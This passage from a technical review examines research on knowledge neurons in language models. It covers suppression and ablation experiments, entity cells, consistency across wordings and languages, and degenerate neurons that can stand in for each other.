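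The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks. A change to a neuron's value vector affects the output in proportion to the neuron's activation, and many random neurons are probably close to inactive on any given prompt. An experimenter can write a new answer into an active neuron whether or not the old one was stored there.

### Ten neurons in larger models

Yu and Ananiadou obtained larger drops with their own score. Intervening on the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons lowered the average probability of the correct token from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons. These are relative drops of 52% and 57%, compared with 29% in BERT.

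The effect of so few neurons is striking, but in some of Yu and Ananiadou's sentences the correct token was not the model's top prediction even before the intervention. They kept every sentence for which it was among the top ten predictions and ranked above other words from the same field of knowledge. If we treat the averages for Llama-7B as a single typical prompt, the intervention lowered the correct token's logit by about one. A top answer stays ahead after a drop of that size if it was more than 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival and the rival's logit does not change.

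High importance scores can also pick out different kinds of neurons. *ACE* (2025), which studies questions that require a model to chain several facts, distinguishes high-scoring neurons whose associated vocabulary includes the correct answer from those whose vocabulary has no such connection. The model still had an accuracy of 59.4% after 27 neurons of the unconnected kind were removed, which *ACE* contrasts with the effect of removing 27 neurons connected to the answer. The importance score alone would not have separated the two groups.

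### Grammar as a test case

Facts are hard to use in suppression tests because a factual question has many possible wrong answers. Niu and colleagues therefore applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, where a sentence often has exactly one correct form and one incorrect form. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" (correct) and "Carl cures that horses" (incorrect).

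From 1,000 such pairs they extracted 283 combinations of a determiner (this, that, these or those) and a noun. They inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences and ran the selection procedure, with the same thresholds as for facts. One neuron in BERT, number 1094 in layer 9, appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, number 2096 in layer 10, appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for the opposite number. (Niu and colleagues count layers from zero.)

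The neurons do affect grammatical number. When Niu and colleagues suppressed the plural neuron, every plural modifier they tested became less likely and most singular ones became more likely. The effect extended to words that had not been used to find the neurons, such as "two", "several" and "every". Suppressing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect.

Yet BERT's choices hardly changed. It preferred the grammatical determiner in 100% of the pairs before suppression and in 94.8% afterwards. In variants of the test, the share fell by 2.6 percentage points with irregular nouns, 2.7 with an adjective before the noun, and 2.0 with both.

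Here, one study measured both the change in probability and the change in choice, using the same set of neurons. Part of the gap between them comes from the scale. Niu and colleagues divide the change in probability by the smaller of the before and after values, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 counts as −100%, and the 29% cut in the earlier example would count as −41%. But most of the gap has the same explanation as it does for facts. BERT preferred "those" to "that" before "horses" so strongly that "those" remained more probable even after the loss.

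BERT passes the test if it gives "those" a higher probability than "that", even if a third word, such as "the", has become its top answer. The 5.2% therefore includes only reversals between the two forms, and BERT's top answer may have changed more often.

Results on agreement between determiner and noun may not carry over to facts such as capitals. Examples of agreement appear constantly in BERT's training text, and the model may have more ways of getting agreement right than it has for a fact about Ireland. Niu and colleagues compare how concentrated the attribution scores are in the two domains, using a measure that is 1 when all prompts for a phenomenon or relation give proportional patterns of scores and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. The agreement tests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and a selection of factual relations between 0.26 and 0.68. By this measure, grammatical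 number is at least as well localized as most facts, so poor localization cannot explain why suppressing its neurons did so little. The measure does not address whether BERT has more backup for grammar than for facts.

Niu and colleagues take their figures for facts from an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who used knowledge neurons to edit two models larger than BERT. The edits succeeded in 47.86% of cases in T5-XL and 1.66% in GPT-J on one collection of facts, and in 22.51% and 11.34% on another. Niu and colleagues call this success rate reliability and use it as evidence against the knowledge neuron thesis. But an edit succeeds only if the model switches from the old answer to one particular new answer, so it fails even when the old answer disappears if a different one replaces it. This happened in about 14% of cases in the updating experiment of Dai and colleagues. A reliability of 1.66%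 therefore doesn't mean that 98.34% of facts survived suppression, and measuring reliability can't replace a suppression test.

Niu and colleagues conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final output. The suppression results support this conclusion. They also make the stronger claim that the neurons hold patterns of word co-occurrence, not knowledge. Their main evidence is that suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical in "scattered rioting" but occurs more often with plural nouns.

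*GKnow* (2026) found a similar lack of specificity with neurons for gender. It used integrated gradients to select neurons on prompts where a model predicts someone's gender from a stereotype, then set those neurons to zero. The probability of the opposite gender rose on the stereotyped prompts, as intended. It also rose on prompts where gender was factual, and the effects of zeroing on those prompts were statistically significant throughout. A test confined to the stereotyped prompts would have missed this damage to the model's factual knowledge of gender.

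### When suppression helps the answer

Suppression can even make the correct answer more probable. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers). He scored the layer's 3,072 neurons by integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and, for each prompt, set the top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by 0.3 to 24.3 points, barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

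Balogh argues that these neurons route information rather than store it. In his account, earlier layers have largely assembled the prediction before the last MLP layer, which mainly adjusts it. He identifies 27 neurons with recognizable functions. Five "Core" neurons push the output toward very common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma. Ten others mainly suppress wrong candidates, five respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs, and seven are active on text that is predictable in various ways. The other 3,045 or so adjust the prediction in ways he could not interpret individually.

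He follows one prediction through the layer, for the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Before the layer adds anything, the residual stream already favors "moon". The Core neurons shift the prediction toward "the", the next group pushes down wrong candidates, and the remaining neurons bring "moon" back. Ten of the 12 prompts he examined this way followed the same pattern. If the suppressed neurons include the Core neurons, their push toward "the" is removed, and the probability of "moon" can rise.

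Two more observations support this reading. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 each ranked in the top 20 on 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers included a capital city, a planet and the symbol for gold. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not score highly on a question about Jupiter.

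Niu and colleagues' published lists provide some independent support. In the same model, the method of Dai and colleagues selected five neurons for masculine pronouns such as "himself". Three of them (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are among Balogh's five Core neurons, so these neurons score highly on a grammatical task as well as on facts.

Balogh also checked whether the last MLP layer could produce answers by itself. He took 160 factual prompts and added up the contributions of the layer's neurons outside the group of 27. The correct token reached the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly ones with very constrained endings, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. So if GPT-2 Small retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it apparently does so before this layer.

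The suppression result is puzzling because, under the formula that Dai and colleagues published, a neuron whose suppression raises the answer's probability has a negative score and should not rank near the top. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would fit his description of them as control points with high influence. In that case, the scores may have correctly marked many of these neurons as lowering the answer's probability, and the increase is no surprise. Or the scores may have been positive and the neurons may interact, so that suppressing 20 together has a different effect from suppressing each alone.

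Balogh's test differed from the one in BERT, where Dai and colleagues suppressed only neurons with clearly positive scores. Facts with different relations rarely shared those neurons, while several of the neurons Balogh identified appeared for nearly every prompt. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or route information.

He has little evidence for where the answer does come from. Ablating attention heads lowered it by only 1.4 points. Copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's did not transfer the capital in any of five attempts, though he treats this as only a consistency check. The study covers one layer of one small model, and 20 prompts is a small sample. The model may not have known some of the facts reliably even before neurons were switched off, since in his larger set of prompts the unmodified model ranked Paris only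 fifth after "France is". The result does refute the general claim that neurons selected for the size of their attribution scores, regardless of sign, must be helping the answer. It is much weaker evidence about positively scored neurons in the middle layers or in larger models.

### Single neurons for people and places

The strongest evidence that one neuron can matter a great deal comes from a method that uses no attribution scores. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for what they call entity cells, meaning MLP neurons that respond to one particular person, place or thing. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about named subjects, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they measured every neuron's activation and standardized it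 against 399 unrelated prompts. If $z$ is the standardized activation, a neuron's stability score is

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}$$

taken over the prompts about one entity. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly to the name, and about equally strongly whatever the prompt asks about it. It takes no account of the model's answer and involves no gradients. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, 99% of the top-scoring cells were in the first six. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons near the top of BERT.

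To test a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model retained facts about the entity, using a scale based on log-probabilities. The intact model scores 1, and the lower reference point is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's. When the factor for Barack Obama's cell (number 10941 in layer 2) reached −3, retention of facts about him fell to 0.123, not much better than with an unfamiliar name. The model still wrote fluently, and its retention of facts about Donald Trump was 0.996.

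That is a far larger and more selective effect than any of the suppression experiments achieved. But a factor of −3 does more than suppress the neuron, which corresponds to a factor of 0. At −3, the cell adds three times its usual output with the sign reversed, so the residual stream moves four times as far from its normal state as it does under suppression. Suppose that Obama's cell and three other neurons each add one unit to the representation of Obama. Suppressing the cell leaves three units, while a factor of −3 cancels all four, including those from the neurons that the experimenter didn't change.

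The factor of 0 is therefore the relevant one for judging whether the neurons are necessary. The 20-step sweep crossed zero on its way to −3, but Yona and colleagues don't report retention at zero. If the loss grew evenly as the factor fell, retention there would be about 0.78, and knowledge of Obama would largely remain. The real decline may not be linear, so the loss at zero could be larger or smaller.

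Yona and colleagues describe the negative factor as a test of causal necessity, but it is better evidence of control. By driving one neuron hard in the wrong direction, an experimenter can block access to one entity while leaving access to another intact. That would be useful to someone who wanted to make a model stop talking about a person, but it does not show that the model needs the neuron.

They ran the same check on all 200 neurons and counted a neuron as trustworthy if negative scaling caused a substantial loss specific to its entity without destabilizing the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 neurons passed. In the instruction-tuned version, 123 passed, and the top neuron was the same in both versions for 190 of the 200 entities. The numbers were much lower in models outside the Qwen family.

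The table also shows how many of the cells that passed could restore an entity when its name was missing. To test this, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity representation, then set the cell, or up to five cells for the entity, to values based on the missing name. An entity counted as restored if the answer regained at least 30% of its normal probability and beat two control conditions by a margin.

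| Model | Cells passing the negative-scaling check, out of 200 | Entities restored, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 restored entities. The intact model had a correct answer among its top five on 109 questions, and setting the matching neuron put a correct answer back in the top five for 63.3% of them. Setting a neuron that belonged to another entity did so for 1.8%, no better than the average representation alone. Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, from values up to 200, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would. The matching neuron still did far better than the wrong one, so these neurons do carry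 information about which entity the question concerns. Like other restoration experiments, this one doesn't show whether the neurons are necessary.

Fewer cells only partly explain the weaker results in other models. In OLMo-7B, negative scaling also harmed recall of the control entity. In Qwen3-8B, a newer Qwen model, the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, while London and Paris separated more cleanly. Yona and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon depends on the model. They suggest that differences in training data could explain this but do not test the idea.

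Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons seem to respond to a word rather than an entity. The published map assigns one neuron to both names in each of these pairs: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the procedure reads activations at the end of the name. Reversing the Madrid neuron would presumably affect the club as well as the city. Trump is an easier control for Obama because their names end in different words.

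Unlike a knowledge neuron, an entity cell helps the model recognize the subject of a question, so disabling it should affect everything the model can say about that subject, including facts that are otherwise intact. To block "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland, one would look for a cell that responds to "Ireland", but disabling it would also suppress answers about Ireland's currency, language and neighbors. Dublin has a cell in Qwen2.5-7B that passed the check, number 3121 in layer 4, but Yona and colleagues found it with prompts that contain the city's name, which "The capital of Ireland is ___" does not.

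## Asking the same fact in other words and other languages

If a few neurons store the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, an attribution method should select those neurons however the question is worded, and suppressing them should remove the answer for every wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B in *Knowledge Localization*. Both predictions failed for a large share of facts.

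### How often the same neurons recur

Their 27,610 facts came from ParaRel, as in the study by Dai and colleagues. But instead of keeping only the neurons that recurred across a fact's prompts, Chen and colleagues selected neurons separately for each wording and measured how many recurred. Their consistency score is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons selected for two or more wordings}}{\text{number of neurons selected for at least one wording}}$$

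Suppose a method selects these neurons for three wordings of the Irish fact:

| Wording | Selected neurons |
|---|---|
| The capital of Ireland is ___ | A, B, C, D |
| Ireland's capital city is ___ | A, B, E, F |
| The Irish capital is ___ | A, G, H, I |

Two of the nine different neurons (A and B) appear for more than one wording, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. A stricter version that counts only neurons selected for every wording would give 1/9. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version so that a method's occasional failure to detect a neuron would matter less. They class a fact as inconsistent if its score is below 0.1, so the Irish fact would count as consistent, even though seven of its nine neurons appear for only one wording.

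They ran the test with the attribution method of Dai and colleagues and two variants of it. The table gives the share of facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent, first with the cutoff of 0.1 and then with a cutoff set by Otsu's method, which picks the split that best separates high scores from low ones. The last column gives the average score over all facts for the method of Dai and colleagues, calculated from the published group averages.

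| Model | Inconsistent, cutoff 0.1 | Inconsistent, Otsu cutoff | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% (cutoff about 0.15) | 0.13 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 70% (about 0.17) | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77% | 70% (about 0.08) | 0.05 |

The 77% for LLaMA3-8B depends on the cutoff used to separate consistent from inconsistent facts. With the fixed cutoff, the model looks much less consistent than LLaMA2-7B, but with Otsu's method the two are about equally consistent. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts. This result adds little, because sorting the facts by score guarantees such a difference.

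The average score doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it is low in all three models. In LLaMA3-8B, about 95% of the neurons selected for a typical fact appear for only one of its wordings. Even the facts classed as consistent have an average score of only 0.16.

Even a small change in wording can change the pattern of neurons. One published example compares "has the position of" with "holds the position of" in GPT-2. The two wordings gave similar patterns for Suleiman I, whose position was shah, but different ones for the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus, whose position was mayor.

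### Erasing a fact under one wording

Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the selected neurons to zero and counted how many top answers changed. They did this with the neurons found for one wording, and again with all the neurons found for any wording of the fact. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

| Neurons set to zero | Type of fact | Answers lost, same wording | Answers lost, other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
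|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording's | Consistent | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| One wording's | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| All wordings' | Consistent | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| All wordings' | Inconsistent | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

The generalization score is the share of answers lost under other wordings. For inconsistent facts it is 0.04, so LLaMA3-8B still gave the right answer to 96% of the reworded questions. For consistent facts it is 0.30.

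The 4% should be compared with the 34% lost under the original wording, since an erasure that fails there is unlikely to work under another wording. The effect on inconsistent facts almost disappears when the wording changes, while the effect on consistent facts carries over completely. But consistency across wordings doesn't make the neurons necessary, because even for consistent facts, about 70% of the answers survived under the wording that the experimenters had used to find the neurons.

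Zeroing the neurons for all wordings raised the generalization score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text and changed half of the answers to unrelated questions. This damage is partly due to the number of neurons zeroed. If nine wordings share almost no neurons, combining their sets means zeroing nearly nine times as many. The pattern was the same in GPT-2, where the generalization score rose from 0.09 to 0.60 and perplexity tripled.

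### Neurons that belong to a question

Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons selected for an inconsistent fact are tied to the question rather than the fact. In their account, which they call query localization, each wording has its own knowledge neurons, and the attention heads determine which become active.

To test the first part, they took one wording at a time and suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons. For inconsistent facts, the wording's own neurons changed the answer's probability considerably more than the neurons found for other wordings. Some of this follows from the definition, because an inconsistent fact has few shared neurons, so suppressing only those common to its other wordings can't do much. All the other wordings' neurons together also had less effect, which is more informative because that set is large.

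The erasure results also fit query localization. With the original wording's neurons set to zero, LLaMA3-8B lost 34% of its answers to that wording. Zeroing the neurons for every other wording as well raised the loss only to 36%, though it did a lot of damage elsewhere. Query localization still doesn't explain why most answers survive. If each wording depended on its own neurons, zeroing all of them should have removed the fact everywhere, but LLaMA3-8B still answered 60% of the other wordings correctly.

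The evidence about attention is weaker. Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention scores at the token positions that received the most attention in each head. The activations of the question's own knowledge neurons fell substantially, those of other neurons changed little, and the correct answer became less probable. This shows that knowledge neurons depend on information that attention brings in, as MLP neurons generally do, but not that attention selects among several stored versions of a fact. A more direct test would change only the attention pattern and check whether the model switches from one wording's neurons to another's while still giving the same answer.

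They also used their hypothesis to design a better erasure method. For each neuron, they take its scores on the different wordings, calculate the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and rank neurons by

$$0.7\,\mu-0.3\,\sigma$$

The ranking favors neurons that contribute consistently across wordings. A neuron that scores 1 on one of nine wordings and 0 on the others gets −0.02, while a neuron that scores 0.15 on all nine gets 0.105. If the top neuron on each wording scores 1, the consistent neuron would not pass Dai and colleagues' cutoff of 0.2 on any of them.

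For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this method scored 0.30 on generalization, compared with 0.04 for the neurons found with a single wording. This is a real improvement, although the model still answered 70% of the reworded questions correctly. The method left 88% of unrelated answers unchanged and raised perplexity by only 9%. When Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts one after another, it scored 0.41 on generalization, against 0.08 for the single-wording neurons.

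The success of this method counts against the hypothesis behind it. If each wording of an inconsistent fact had its own separate neurons, the method would find none that contribute under many wordings. It works because some neurons do, and selecting neurons one wording at a time misses them.

### Noise in the selection

The low consistency scores could also mean that the attribution methods are unreliable. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, take this view in *One Mind, Many Tongues*. They use the same combination of mean and standard deviation but describe the variation between wordings as uncertainty about where the neurons are.

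A few stray neurons can make the consistency score very low even when the method finds the same real neuron for every wording. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and for each one the method selects the real neuron plus three stray neurons that are different every time. The score is 1/(1 + 27), or 0.036, which is close to the average of 0.03 for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. With three wordings, the same fact would score 0.10.

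The agreement between the three attribution methods doesn't rule this out. All three use integrated gradients and differ mainly in the starting point of the path, so they may well share the same errors. Individually, the methods classed 82% to 85% of facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent. All three agreed on 77% of facts, compared with about 59% if their results were independent.

Random error can't explain the erasure results, however. Erasure removed 34% of answers under the wording used to select the neurons but only 4% under other wordings. Neurons selected by mistake should do no more damage under that wording than under the others, so many of the neurons that don't recur do affect the question for which the method selected them.

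The attributed neurons may not store the fact. A neuron that responds to "holds the position of" could help the model recognize what kind of answer to give, and suppressing it would impair answers only to prompts that use that wording. The results so far are consistent with a mixture of neurons that process particular wordings and weaker contributors, shared across wordings, that the selection often misses. This mixture could explain the results without a separate copy of the fact for each wording.

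A high consistency score would not show that the neurons store the fact either. Balogh found that some neurons rank near the top for almost every fact, and these would recur across the wordings of any one fact without storing it.

### From one language to another

Translation changes nearly every token of a question, so neurons that matter in several languages are better candidates for storing a fact than neurons found in one. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such neurons in two multilingual models, m-BERT and mGPT. They selected neurons for the same fact in English and in Chinese, and called those in both sets language-independent knowledge neurons. Most were in the last one or two layers.

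The term "language-independent" can be confusing because *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) uses it for facts that a model represents separately in each language, not for facts whose representation is shared across languages. The paper compared the 50 most active neurons for a fact across languages and found both patterns, with the amount of overlap depending on the fact.

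Chen and colleagues tested the shared neurons by suppressing and amplifying them. For each operation, they divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios.

| Neurons edited | English, m-BERT / mGPT | Chinese, m-BERT / mGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.4 / 2.5 | 7.2 / 8.9 |
| Found in the other language | 2.1 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 2.4 |
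| Both languages' neurons in turn | 3.8 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 3.7 |

In Chinese, shared neurons did much better than the alternatives. In English, they barely beat the neurons found in Chinese, and editing both languages' neurons in turn worked better. The ratios measure how selective an edit is, so they don't show whether the model lost the fact. A ratio of 4 could come from drops of 40% and 10%, or of 4% and 1%.

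Cao and colleagues counted top answers in seven languages, including English, Chinese, Finnish and Korean. They scored neurons across several wordings in each language and then across the languages. If their erasure scores are shares of lost answers, as in *Knowledge Localization*, zeroing the neurons removed an average of 68% of answers in LLaMA3-8B, ranging from 62% in Chinese to 81% in Finnish, and 62% of answers to reworded questions. This is the broadest loss of facts in any of these experiments.

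But the procedure did not isolate the facts. It changed 90% of unrelated answers, and zeroing the same number of random neurons changed 93%. Zeroing random neurons also removed 41% of the target answers, which suggests that much of the loss was general damage. Cao and colleagues explain that they had to edit a relatively large number of neurons to affect several languages at once. The two figures for random neurons are hard to reconcile, since neurons chosen at random should disturb target and unrelated facts about equally. The model may have answered the unrelated questions less firmly.

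A later experiment controls for general damage more carefully. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained models with a billion parameters on English and one other language. They used facts that a model answered correctly in both languages and whose answers are spelled differently in each, which prevents a name like "Paris" from creating an apparent overlap. Then they ablated the top 100 neurons found in one language and measured the drop $d$ in the answer's log-probability in the other. To remove the effect of neurons that support factual recall in general, they subtracted the drop $b$ caused by ablating neurons selected for a different fact:

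$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{d_{\text{cross}}-b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}}-b_{\text{own}}}$$

Here "own" neurons were found in the language of the test, and "cross" neurons in the other language. A rate of 1 would mean that ablating neurons found in English does as much fact-specific damage to the German answer as ablating neurons found in German. Ablating the other language's neurons hurt recall beyond the baseline, but generally much less than ablating the test language's own, so the models only partly shared facts between languages. Sharing increased when the tokenizer gave the second language a fairer portion of the vocabulary. The number of neurons two languages share can therefore depend on how a model splits text into tokens, as well as on which facts it stores.

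Partial sharing makes sense if languages share some steps of recall in a model but not others. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) traced recall in ten languages by copying internal states between prompts. It concluded that the representations of the subject and the relation are multilingual, but the step that extracts the answer is language-specific. Suppressing a neuron involved in extraction would then affect "Dublin" in English but not "Baile Átha Cliath" in Irish.

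Neurons from the earlier steps carry over better to other wordings and languages, but they are less specific to one fact. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues studied respond to a name across spellings and languages, and they concern everything about the entity. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that respond to a relation, such as a company's headquarters, regardless of which company the question names. Some of these neurons also affected answers about the relation in other languages. Zeroing 3,000 of them lowered accuracy on most relations, but reduced it to zero for only one relation in one of the two models.

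Neurons shared across languages can also be important for producing text at all. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that deactivating such neurons raised perplexity sharply in every language, often by several orders of magnitude more than deactivating neurons exclusive to one language. The study selected neurons for their importance to whole languages, not to particular facts. Still, anyone who suppresses shared neurons to remove a fact in all languages has to check that the model can still answer other questions.

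## Facts spread over several neurons and several routes

A model may keep its answer after a few neurons are suppressed because other neurons supply the same answer. In the toy case $\min(1,a+b)$, either neuron is enough, so an experimenter has to suppress both. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen and colleagues searched for real neurons that behave this way, which they call degenerate knowledge neurons. The name comes from biology, where degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job.

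### Pairs that can replace each other

Let $D$ be a set of knowledge neurons for one fact, and let $L(S)$ be the drop in the answer's probability when the experimenter suppresses the neurons in $S$. The set $D$ is degenerate if

$$L(S)\le T_{\text{low}}\ \text{ for every } S\subsetneq D,\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(D)>T_{\text{high}}$$

The probability the model assigns to the fact must fall only a little while at least one neuron in the set is active, and a lot once all of them are off. The experimenter chooses the thresholds for "a little" and "a lot" in advance.

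The earlier example with Dublin's logit at 14 meets both conditions if the thresholds are, say, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppressing one of the two neurons lowers the probability by 0.16, and suppressing both lowers it by 0.96. Yet the neurons just add to the same logit and don't hold two copies of the fact.

A set of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets, which is over a million for 20 neurons. Chen and colleagues therefore look only for pairs. They suppress each neuron alone and keep those whose loss is no more than $T_{\text{low}}$. Then they suppress every pair of the remaining neurons and keep the pairs whose loss exceeds $T_{\text{high}}$. For 20 neurons, this takes at most 20 single suppressions and 190 double ones, and the total number grows with $n^2$.

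This search can't find a group of three neurons if any one of them is enough to produce the fact, because suppressing two always leaves the third. It also covers only neurons that the attribution method selected, so it misses backup neurons with low attribution scores.

Chen and colleagues found degenerate pairs in both m-BERT and m-GPT, mostly in the same layers as the other knowledge neurons. They defined these as pairs in which suppressing one neuron has little effect but suppressing both has a large effect. They don't report the average effects, so their size in these two models is unclear. They also found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which suggests that the pairs don't simply consist of one neuron per language.

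Degenerate neurons overlap on some facts but not on others. They differ from exact duplicates, where an engineer could delete one without losing anything. Suppose one neuron contributes to "Dublin" and to Ireland's currency, and another contributes to "Dublin" and to the names of Irish rivers. Deleting either one leaves "Dublin" in place but may damage another fact, and deleting both to remove "Dublin" may damage two others.

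The formal definition doesn't capture this difference, since both of its conditions concern a single fact and exact duplicates would also meet them. Chen and colleagues do have some indirect evidence that the neurons serve other facts. They took degenerate neurons that recurred across some of a relation's facts and used their average activation to judge whether statements from the rest were true. In m-BERT, this gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.54 in English, compared with 0.36 when the model judged the statements directly. The neurons therefore carry some information about facts that weren't used to select them.

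### Groups of any size

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, dropped the restriction to pairs. In their definition, a degenerate set consists of several groups of neurons $B_1,\dots,B_s$, each able to express the fact by itself. If $P(B_i)$ is the answer's probability with group $B_i$ active, then

$$P(B_i)\approx P(B_1,\dots,B_s)\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad P(\varnothing)\ll P(B_i)$$

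where $P(\varnothing)$ is the probability with every group suppressed.

The method groups knowledge neurons by how strongly they connect. The distance between two neurons in adjacent layers is $1/|w|$, where $w$ is their connection weight. For neurons further apart, it is the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer have an infinite distance because information doesn't flow directly between them. The method then raises a distance threshold from zero and joins neurons that lie within it. It keeps the groups that stay the same over a wide range of thresholds and give the answer a probability of at least 0.3. One weakness is that the distance ignores the sign of the weight, so two neurons with strongly opposed effects count as close.

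The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B and suppressed the groups in each set one after another. As long as one group remained, the answer lost less than 20% of its probability. Suppressing the last group raised the loss to roughly 40–60%. One would expect this jump if the groups can replace each other.

Even so, a loss of 40–60% may not change the answer. In the earlier example, the answer had a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.15. If the other tokens gained the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the answer would still rank first after a 50% cut but not after a 60% cut. The results therefore show that the groups together contribute to the answer's probability, but not that the model needs them to express the fact.

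The jump was also much smaller for some sets. With two groups, suppressing both caused a drop 45 percentage points larger than suppressing one in GPT-2, but only 13 points larger in LLaMA2-7B, where two general-purpose clustering methods did slightly better. For pairs from the older search, the difference was 1.7 and 3.0 points. At least in these models, most of those pairs hardly behave like neurons that can replace each other.

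Degenerate neurons may help a model answer questions that contain errors. Chen and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced parts of a question at random. These errors barely lowered the probability that intact models gave the answer, but lowered it by roughly 30–50% when the degenerate neurons were suppressed.

### Thousands of small contributions

Liu and colleagues found a related pattern on a larger scale in the relation-specific neurons of Llama-2. They ranked neurons by how well their activation separated prompts about one relation from prompts about others, rather than by an attribution score. They also defined neurons more broadly than usual, counting each output of an MLP layer's three weight matrices, which gives the 7B model 835,584 neurons.

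For each of 12 relations, Liu and colleagues switched off between 10 and 50,000 of the top-ranked neurons and tested the model on 50 facts that they had not used for the ranking. Accuracy fell as they switched off more neurons, but at very different rates across relations. For the constellations that stars belong to, switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons off, which is 6% of the model's neurons. They suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons, but they don't test this.

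They also checked whether the newly suppressed neurons alone caused the later failures. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model got 103 facts right with the top 1,000 neurons off but wrong with the top 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got 25 of those facts wrong. It got the other 78 right with either group off and failed on them only when both were off.

This resembles degeneracy, but measured by changed answers rather than lost probability. The neurons are not necessarily spare copies of one another. If each group adds to the answer's lead over the alternatives, the answer can keep its lead when one group is suppressed and lose it when both are. The results also differed between relations. The additional 2,000 neurons were enough to explain 11 of 20 failures for athletes' positions but none of the 14 for constellations.

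Common facts tended to be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together in documents from Dolma, an open text collection they used as a stand-in for Llama-2's training data. In 9 of 12 relations for the 7B model and 9 of 11 for the 13B model, facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons had higher counts than facts that did not. Only the 13B result was statistically significant ($p=0.03$, against $p=0.11$ for the 7B model).

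Switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect, so general damage doesn't explain the failures at that number. Beyond 3,000 to 10,000 neurons, however, accuracy on other relations also fell. Switching off 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. An experimenter who keeps switching off more neurons until the last fact disappears may therefore be breaking the model rather than removing the relation.

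### Several routes to one answer

Different types of components can also contribute to the same answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

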